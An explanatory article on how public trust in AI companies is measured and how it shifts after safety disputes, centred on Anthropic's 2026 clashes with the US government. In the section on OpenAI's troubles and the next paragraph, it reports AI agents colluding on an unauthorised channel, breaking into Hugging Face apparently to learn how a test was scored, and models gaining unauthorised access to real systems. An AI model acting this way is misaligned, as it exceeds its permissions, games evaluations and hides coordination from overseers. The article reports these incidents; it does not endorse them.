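# How Public Trust in AI Companies Changes After Safety Disputes

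## What trust in a company means and how it is measured

Public trust in a company is the willingness of ordinary people to depend on it in matters they cannot check or control. AI companies need a good deal of this trust because few chatbot users can inspect the model or find out what happens to the text they type. A public dispute over safety gives users a reason to reconsider whether to take the company's word.

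Two such disputes arose in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. In February, Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June, US officials asked it to fix or withdraw a model called Fable 5, which they thought unsafe; whether Anthropic refused is disputed. Anthropic therefore wanted more caution than the government did in February and, by the officials' account, less in June. It is hard to tell whether defying the government makes a company more or less credible, and for how long, partly because polls, download charts and news coverage measure different things that are all called trust.

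### Trust and the things people mistake for it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Much later research builds on this definition. Because trust is a willingness, a person can trust a company before risking anything, and the risk comes when they act on that trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman were writing about bosses and employees, and they warned that their propositions might not carry over to other relationships, so applying them to the public and a technology company extends them beyond their original setting.

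In *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, Colquitt and Rodell use the same model to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the party being judged. The table sets out both, along with some other ideas that are often confused in polls and headlines.

| Idea | What it is | A question that would get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the company | Would you let its AI handle your medical records? |
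| Trustworthiness | The qualities that would justify depending on it | Is the company competent? Is it honest? |
| Credibility | Belief in what the company says | Do you believe it when it says a model is safe? |
| Favourability | Liking or disliking | Is your opinion of it favourable or unfavourable? |
| Reputation | General standing among many people | How do you rate its products, conduct and leadership? |
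| Awareness | Having heard of it | How much have you heard about it? |
| Use | What people do | How often did you use its chatbot last month? |

Use is the easiest of these to mistake for trust. A paralegal might draft letters with a chatbot every working day because her firm pays for it, yet she leaves out clients' names, checks each citation, and thinks the maker would sell her data if it could get away with it. Mayer and colleagues would call this cooperation without trust. It happens when outside controls would punish bad behaviour, when nothing important is at stake, or when people have no real alternative.

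There are probably many people like her. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of US adults, 24% used chatbots daily and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. These figures don't prove that the two groups overlap, since they add up to only 83%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence because it split survey answers by how much people used AI. It found that 69% of heavy users expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, the same share as among light users.

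### Three grounds for trust

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability means skill in a particular area. A company may be very good at building models and poor at keeping them secure, so "An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" argues that the question "do you trust them?" must also specify "to do what?" Benevolence is the belief that the company wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit it makes. Integrity is the belief that the company keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable.

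That last condition matters a great deal for a company that defies a government. A firm devoted to profit at any cost is consistent, but only people who accept profit at any cost would say it has integrity. Similarly, a refusal to supply autonomous weapons may look like integrity to people who fear such weapons, while the same consistency may look like arrogance to people who think elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools. One act can therefore raise trust in one part of the public and lower it in another, and the overall average would change very little.

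Judgments of trustworthiness also depend on context. Mayer and colleagues describe a middle manager whose decision looks inconsistent with earlier ones. Employees doubt the manager's integrity until they learn that the order came from above. By extension, people can learn less about a company's character from what it is forced to do than from what it visibly chooses to do.

The 1995 paper also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before people have had dealings that could show them any goodwill. Most of the public never gets past that stage with an AI company, so a safety dispute plausibly affects trust mainly by changing how people judge the company's integrity. The paper offered its proposal as a proposition to test and presented no data.

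### Competence failures, integrity failures and spillover

When something goes wrong, people ask whether the company failed in competence or integrity. A competence failure is harm caused by a lack of skill or care, as when testers miss a trick that makes a model give dangerous instructions. An integrity failure is harm caused by dishonesty or broken principles, as when the company knew about the trick and told customers that the model was safe.

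People judge competence and honesty differently. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Skilled people sometimes perform badly, so one poor performance proves little, while one excellent performance is strong evidence of skill. Dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, so one honest act proves little, but one dishonest act is strong evidence of dishonesty because most of us assume that an honest person would not cheat at all. Kim and colleagues write that one home run makes someone a home-run hitter and one embezzlement makes someone an embezzler. Kurt Dirks, one of the co-authors, concluded in Washington University in St. Louis' account of the work, also titled *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, that once people attribute a breach to a lack of integrity, it outweighs any later repentance.

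The event itself rarely shows which kind of failure it was, and much of a contested safety incident is an argument over that question. The argument can damage trust before anyone resolves it. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which people readily believed unsubstantiated accusations.

Spillover is a change in trust in one company caused by another company's conduct. An accusation against one AI developer may lead people to suspect all of them, or it may increase trust in a rival that now looks careful by contrast.

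### What each kind of evidence can miss

A one-off poll measures opinion over a few days, so it cannot show change. Polls about little-known firms also include many people without a settled view. In *Few People Trust AI*, a US survey by the reputation consultancy Caliber, almost half the respondents were neutral on whether AI companies use the technology responsibly.

Pollsters who repeat a question sometimes draw a new sample each time. In other polls, called panels, they question the same people again, which removes random differences between samples and makes smaller changes easier to detect. But panels lose members, and answering questions about AI may lead people to pay more attention to it.

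Reputation scores combine several ratings, typically of products, conduct and leadership, into one number. They are useful for ranking companies, but a popular new product can raise the score while belief in the company's honesty falls. Tracking perceived integrity requires the separate ratings.

Downloads, cancellations and spending records show what people actually did, but their reasons are hard to determine. A person may install an app to reward a company's stand (a buycott, the opposite of a boycott), because it was in the news, or because a new version came out that week. Others stay with a company they distrust because their employer pays for it or their files are stored there. Such data also leave out everyone who is not a customer, which can be nearly everyone. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 6% of US adults said they had ever used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

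Sentiment scores come from software that sorts posts or articles into positive and negative, or into finer categories. Simple positive-or-negative scoring counts a complaint about a price rise the same as an accusation of lying. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, used a more careful and laborious method. The researchers ran two language models over 5,000 posts and kept those that both models labelled as trust, distrust or both. Paid annotators then labelled a sample of 3,000 posts, in part by the ground of trust each one touched on, such as integrity or benevolence. Even this method covers only people who post, who are a small and talkative part of the public.

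### How much of a change can be chance

A poll of 1,000 people will not exactly match the whole population, because a different 1,000 would have answered a little differently. For a random sample the size of this error is easy to work out. With answers split near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% level of confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points either way.

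A comparison of two polls carries the error of both, so the two quantities under the root add up:

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 ÷ 1,000) = 0.044, or about 4.4 points.

Suppose 50% of one sample trust a company in January and 46% of another sample trust it in March. That four-point fall could be chance. Even if opinion had not changed, about one pair of polls in twenty would differ by more than 4.4 points. *Sampling Error* (2008), a guide by ABC News' polling unit, gives 4.5 because the unit rounds to the nearest half point.

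In practice the threshold is usually higher, because pollsters weight their samples, counting some respondents for more than others so that the sample matches the population. This widens the error by a factor called the design effect. The Annenberg survey had a design effect of 1.67, which would turn 4.4 points into about 5.7. Subgroups require larger changes. Between two samples of 280 Republicans, a change under roughly 8 points can be chance. Net scores, meaning favourable minus unfavourable, are also noisier. In an example from Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls*, two polls with three-point margins leave an uncertainty of plus or minus 8 points on a change in a candidate's lead. ABC News notes that nobody can calculate a sampling margin for internet panels that people join by choice.

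The Annenberg survey interviewed largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose 2.5 points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so it may not have risen at all. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose 11.8 points, with the whole plausible range well above zero.

Sampling is only one source of error in polls. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, reports that 55% of polls in the 2020 US election missed the gap between the candidates by more than their stated margin, and describes a proposal to double the margin. The doubled margin may be a little too wide for changes over time, because if a pollster's method leans the same way in January and March, much of the lean cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

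### When the question moves the answer

Question wording can affect poll results more than everything described in the last few paragraphs. *Questionnaire design* (2020) reports that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq in January 2003, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Answers about trust in AI also depend on what the question asks. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adults how far they trusted AI to do different things, 47% trusted it to give accurate information and 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Either figure could accurately be reported as "trust in AI".

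Changes in question wording between polls are a less obvious problem. Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use rose from 33% of US adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but they note that the earlier poll asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one.

Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a "not sure" option, because some people will give an opinion on almost anything if asked for one. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, describes a British poll in which 18% took a side on a law that does not exist. In the older American experiments behind it, about a third of people gave a view on invented or very obscure laws, but only around one in ten did when interviewers offered a "no opinion" option up front. The problem also affects polls about real laws. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, warn that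 polls on a law as poorly understood as the USA Patriot Act can create opinions instead of measuring them.

The share of people who give no opinion also varies widely. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, the share choosing "cannot assess" ran from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and older people, women and less educated people were more likely to give no opinion. Dropping these answers leaves a sample that is younger, more male and more educated than the public the poll is meant to represent. *Conditional Values* (2026) points out that "don't know" does not mean "never heard of it" in a widely used international survey that offers both answers.

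Low awareness distorts trust figures most when a dispute makes an obscure company famous. For example, a poll might find that 36% of the public trust a company, 24% distrust it and 40% are not sure. If half of the unsure group form a view after a month of headlines and split evenly, trust rises by 10 points to 46% and distrust rises by 10 points to 34%. The company could truthfully announce the rise in trust. But among people with an opinion, the share who trust it has fallen from 60% to 57.5%, even though nobody who already had a view has changed it.

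### What would show that a dispute changed trust

Measuring a change in trust requires, at a minimum, asking the same question before and after the dispute. Pew Research Center says the question should also appear in a similar place in the questionnaire, since earlier questions affect later answers. The survey method, the population and the "not sure" option must also stay the same. Even then, two polls are weak evidence. A series is better because it shows whether trust was already changing before the dispute, and only polls taken months later can show how long an effect lasts. Answers also need to be split by party, because opposite shifts can cancel out in the total. In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% lacked confidence in AI companies, the same as in 2024, but Democrats had become more doubtful and Republicans less.

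A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a dispute from that of everything else that happened in the same weeks. That requires a comparison with a company that wasn't in the dispute, over the same period. If trust in the company at the centre rises from 40% to 47% while trust in a rival rises from 38% to 43%, subtracting the rival's change leaves 2 points that the dispute might explain. With four separate samples of 1,000, the margin of error on those 2 points is about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance, even though the company's 7-point rise looked solid on its own. Asking the same respondents about both companies usually narrows the margin.

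The dispute may also change trust in the rival, which complicates the choice of rival. If it lowered trust in the rival, subtracting the rival's change adds that loss to the first company's result as a gain. If it raised trust in the whole industry, the subtraction removes part of the real effect. A second comparison with a firm outside AI, such as a bank or carmaker, helps distinguish these cases. The only data that cannot be collected later is the poll from before the dispute. Asking people afterwards whether they trust a company more than they used to is a poor replacement, because they answer from what they think of it now.

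## What happened in the AI safety disputes of 2026

A before-and-after comparison needs a dividing date, and the Pentagon refusal has several possible ones. Anthropic and the Pentagon began arguing in private in the autumn of 2025, news outlets began reporting on the dispute in January 2026, and President Trump made it national news on 27 February. A poll from early February is a fair "before" for most Americans, though less so for people who follow defence technology. The Fable 5 dispute is easier to date because the model was shut down worldwide three days after its release.

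### The contract and its two limits

Much of what outsiders know about the first dispute comes from the lawsuits that followed it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the uncontested facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

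Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy, which lists what customers promise not to do with it. The Pentagon's version was looser than the public's. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

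In autumn 2025, Anthropic and officials were discussing a new deployment when the officials told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, including one on mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal, because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

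Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems are too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on the problem. News coverage and politicians tended to treat the two limits as a single moral stand. The public can judge Anthropic's integrity by the first, but the second is largely an admission to its biggest-name customer that its product wasn't good enough for the job.

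### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said other vendors had never raised them. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential. He said the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

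At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted that a "radical left, woke company" would not dictate how the military fights. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave those that relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

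Under the law Hegseth used, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, for example by hiding an unwanted function in it. Congress created the power in 2010 because it was worried about a globalised electronics industry, and the Pentagon's instructions at the time mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The designation lets the secretary keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but not forbid contractors to deal with that supplier elsewhere, so Hegseth's post claimed far more authority than the law gave him.

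The office that runs the government's shared technology suspended Claude the same day anyway. The Treasury, the State Department, the nuclear regulator and the Department of Veterans Affairs were among the agencies that followed within a week. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The email became public only through the litigation.

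### The Pentagon's reasons

In a four-page memo, Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and that the company had become hostile and was using the talks for publicity. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which is a much more alarming demand than two lines in a usage policy.

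The evidence for that last charge is thin. Michael later said it referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the limits. The call would have applied only to uses that the policy banned, though a general could understandably dislike having to make it during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other say in operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

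The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to support what the memo said about sabotage. Anthropic cannot change a model or switch it off after handing it over, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government had dropped its claim about backdoor access by the time Lin ruled. It still argued that officials could not "trust" Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because the company had criticised the Pentagon in the press.

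Thayer (2026) made a better version of the government's argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepted that judges may review national security claims but said the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That a delivered model cannot change addresses the fear of sabotage, but planners will also need next year's model, from a company that has already refused once. This is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do. She objected to the punishment that went beyond that.

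### OpenAI's deal and Anthropic's weaker pledge

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI said its deal also had safeguards. Critics replied that a contract built around lawful use lets the government do anything the law allows, which was Amodei's worry about surveillance. Within days, OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans more explicitly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

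In a memo to his staff on 27 February, which the news site The Information published the following week, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon lies. He was not a neutral judge of either. His account made Anthropic the hero and OpenAI the villain, so it is hard to tell whether people who came to like Anthropic more approved of its refusal or disliked the timing of OpenAI's deal.

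Anthropic had also loosened one of its own promises that week. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for developing more powerful models, had committed it to stop training such models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in the new version and promised regular public reports on risk instead. It reasoned that a pause by a single careful developer would achieve little while others pressed ahead.

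The change to the scaling policy is relevant to judging Anthropic's integrity. Admirers could say that the two decisions concern different things, since the usage policy limits customers and the scaling policy limits Anthropic itself. Sceptics could say that the company kept its usage policy even though it would lose a customer, but loosened its scaling policy when it might fall behind competitors. The ultimatum got far more attention, and most people who heard about one decision probably never heard about the other. Comparing trust in Anthropic before and after late February measures the response to both.

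### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. People easily confuse the cases, and each side has had a federal court agree with it.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | The 2010 defence provision, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
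| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Ruling in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She cited the government's conduct as evidence that it had never really feared sabotage. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic briefed officials on a new model called Mythos, and White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on it. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use the model.

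The appeals court deferred more to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case ran, weighing a contained financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough reason to think it could be unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Hegseth posted that the ruling had confirmed Anthropic as a supply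 chain risk.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to the summary in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

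*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre, reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved Maven, its system for analysing intelligence data, to other companies' models. Anthropic may still win the legal argument.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks, among other things. Within three days, US officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about which kind this was.

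Officials and Anthropic spoke by telephone on 12 June. The officials say they asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company declined. Anthropic says it asked for details of the problem and never refused.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, the government sent Anthropic a letter imposing an export control. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries and people, and can apply to foreigners inside the United States. The government barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

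*Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, by the digital-policy project CADE, notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all customers from the two models, including Americans, because it said it could not otherwise be sure of complying. That is believable, since chatbot companies do not ordinarily check their users' citizenship. It also meant that people who lost access could blame either Anthropic or the government. The government lifted the controls around the end of June, between two and three weeks after imposing them.

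Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the demonstration it watched turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It said that before the release, testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It had also warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

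Some of Anthropic's statement is easy to believe. Officials could have contradicted the claim about government testing if it were false, and the warning at launch was on the record. The claim that the weakness was trivial is harder to verify, because it is the company's judgement of its own product on the night it lost that product, and outsiders could not repeat the test without knowing the method. Anthropic also did not mention any request to fix or withdraw the model, and the word "refused" depends on whether it received one.

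The two accounts of the calls may be closer than they look. An engineer who asks for details of a bug before pulling a product used around the world is following normal practice. An official who thinks the bug is an immediate danger may hear that request as a refusal. If that is what happened, neither side needs to be lying. But the public had to choose between accounts that lead to very different judgments. On Anthropic's account, the worst charge is a competence failure, a gap in safeguards of the kind every developer has. On the officials' account, the company knew of a danger and kept selling the product, which is much closer to an integrity failure, the kind that Kim and colleagues found harder to recover from.

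### OpenAI's troubles from July to November

Any measurement of trust taken after July also reflects an incident at OpenAI. That month, a group of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills that was supposed to be contained. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

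In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay probably matters more for trust than the breach, because waiting to tell the victim looks deliberate.

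On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In November California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The suit alleges that the attack was the foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

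On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A rival's scandal is therefore a poor control for Anthropic's disputes after July, because the public had similar reasons to worry about both companies.

### Refusing to loosen and refusing to withdraw

Anthropic's disputes with the government in February and June should mean different things to someone deciding whether to believe the company. In February, Anthropic kept its safeguards when the government wanted fewer. In June, if the officials are right, the government wanted a product off the market and Anthropic continued to sell it.

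Amodei's refusal in February is evidence of sincerity partly because of the money at stake. He refused two days after hearing what the Pentagon would do, and the company later gave the court evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A firm that only pretended to care about surveillance would have had every reason to sign. The refusal is therefore a costly signal, an act that is informative because an insincere company would find it too expensive to imitate, although it becomes less costly if the stand brings in enough new customers. Keeping a new model on sale is less informative, because a careful company that thought the danger trivial would do it, and so would a reckless one that did not care.

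People also disagree about which side was the cautious one. Trump said that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk, and someone who accepts that will think the company endangered others in February too. In June, Anthropic responded that the danger barely existed. It did not openly disobey a legal order in either dispute. The February demand was for a change to a contract, which a supplier may refuse, and when the export-control letter arrived in June, the company complied the same day while objecting publicly. It even wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. A survey that asks whether AI companies should stand up to the government on safety will therefore collect one answer to two questions, since someone could consistently approve of Anthropic's conduct in February and be appalled by it in June.

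## Theory and experiments on losing and regaining trust

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It shows how much a costly signal, such as refusing a government's demand, should change an observer's mind. The percentages in the example below are made up and do not describe any real company.

### What a refusal should tell an observer

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company puts safety first. The government tells the company to loosen its safeguards or lose a large contract, and the company refuses. The voter reckons that a sincere company would refuse 80% of the time and that an insincere one, which mainly wants the contract, would refuse 20% of the time. Out of 100 companies like this one, 30 would be sincere and 24 of those would refuse. The other 70 would be insincere and 14 of those would refuse. So 24 of the 38 refusals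 would come from sincere companies:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63

His belief that the company puts safety first should rise from 30% to 63%.

The rise depends on how much the company loses by refusing. If defiance brought admiring headlines and a rush of subscribers, an insincere company might refuse 60% of the time, and the same refusal would lift his belief only to 36%. When the government wants a product withdrawn, a sincere company might still refuse 30% of the time because it thinks the danger is trivial, but an insincere company protecting its revenue might refuse 70% of the time. A refusal would then lower his belief to about 16%.

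| Demand | Sincere company refuses | Insincere company refuses | Belief after a refusal | Belief if the company gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen safeguards; refusing is expensive | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Loosen safeguards; publicity makes refusing cheap | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Withdraw a profitable product | 30% | 70% | 16% | 50% |

The last column matters because rivals often face the same demand. In the first row, the figure for a company that signs falls from 30% to 10%, so one firm's refusal can make another firm less credible for doing what most suppliers do.

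People can also disagree about which row applies without either side reasoning badly. Someone who thinks that a responsible American company gives the military whatever it lawfully asks for might apply the third row to the Pentagon refusal. If half the public reasons from the first row and half from the third, belief rises by 33 points in the first half and falls by 14 in the second, so the average rises by only about 9 points, to 39%.

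A disputed refusal should have less effect than a clear one. A reader who applies the third row to the Fable 5 dispute, and thinks it equally likely that Anthropic did or didn't refuse, should end up halfway between 16% and 50%, at about 33%, which is almost where she started. The dispute should hurt the company mainly among people who already lean towards the officials' account.

The example has only two kinds of company, but a firm might also refuse because its leaders dislike the president or because its engineers would quit if it signed. The more such firms there are, the less observers can learn about safety from a refusal. Observers also have to know roughly how much money the company gave up, and most people will never look up the value of a defence contract. A refusal is evidence of a company's motives but not much evidence of its ability, since a company can be sincere about its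 safety policy and still release a model that is easy to trick.

Lies affect belief far more than refusals do. As Kim and colleagues explain, people discount honest behaviour when the person stood to gain from it or when somebody was watching. The first reason doesn't apply to an expensive refusal. But if an honest company would mislead the public on 1 occasion in 100 and a dishonest one on 50, the voter who was 63% confident that the company was honest should be only about 3% confident after catching it in a lie.

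### Apology, denial and silence

Most experiments on broken trust study what an accused party says afterwards. In the first of two experiments, Kim and colleagues asked 200 students, most of them graduate business students, to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter said the applicant had been accused, in her last job, of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough (a competence failure), and in others of doing it deliberately (an integrity failure). She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

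Apologising generally worked better than denying when an accountant was accused of ignorance, and denying worked better when the accusation was deliberate cheating. An apology both confirms guilt and promises improvement. People readily believe that an ignorant accountant can learn, so the promise helps more than the admission hurts. They doubt that a cheat will reform, so they take the apology mainly as an admission of guilt.

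The applicant's words affected the students' opinion of her more than what they would do. The standardised coefficient, a measure of the strength of an effect, was 0.44 for her perceived integrity, 0.20 for willingness to hire her and 0.14 for the responsibilities they would give her. This experiment found no significant effect on the scale closest to trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but the second experiment found one.

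In the second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant either guilty or innocent. The pattern from the first experiment held. Students thought less of her when her answer turned out to be false, whether she had denied something she did or apologised for something she had not done. But when the board found her guilty of deliberate cheating, students who had heard her deny it rated her about as highly on most measures as students who had heard her confess. This gives people accused of dishonesty a reason to deny it whether or not they are guilty, so a denial alone is weak evidence of innocence.

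In a pilot study, 71 other students lowered their ratings of the applicant's competence and integrity as soon as the recruiter mentioned the tax return, before she had answered the accusation. This happened for both kinds of failure, and her answer only partly restored the ratings. *How Can It Be Made Right Again?* (Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger, 2022), a review of four decades of research, counts any rise in trust from its level after the transgression as repair, but only a return to its earlier level as complete repair. By that standard, Kim and colleagues observed incomplete repair, though they inferred this by comparing different groups of students.

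The tax return was the same in every version of the experiment, and only the explanation for the error changed. An apology after a contested safety incident should therefore help if the public concludes that the company lacked skill or care, but may make things worse if the public concludes that the company was dishonest.

Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, ran two laboratory studies with participants from two countries and found that saying nothing was a poor response to accusations of either dishonesty or incompetence. Silence leaves the question of guilt unanswered in the first case, as an apology does, and offers no improvement in the second, as a denial does.

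The results are less consistent when the accused is an organisation. Specialists in crisis communication have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image. Fuoli et al. compared this advice with the laboratory findings and reported that denial outperformed apology. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 participants, found that apologising after an ethical failure had mixed effects. Apology gained some trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept blame, but it also lost some, probably because it accepts responsibility. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six approaches among customers and found apology and denial the most effective. It would be premature to conclude that companies should deny every charge of dishonesty.

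### Broken promises over repeated rounds

Kim and colleagues had students judge a stranger once, whereas *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust through seven rounds of a game played for real money. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much, if any, to send back. Handing over the money therefore required trust.

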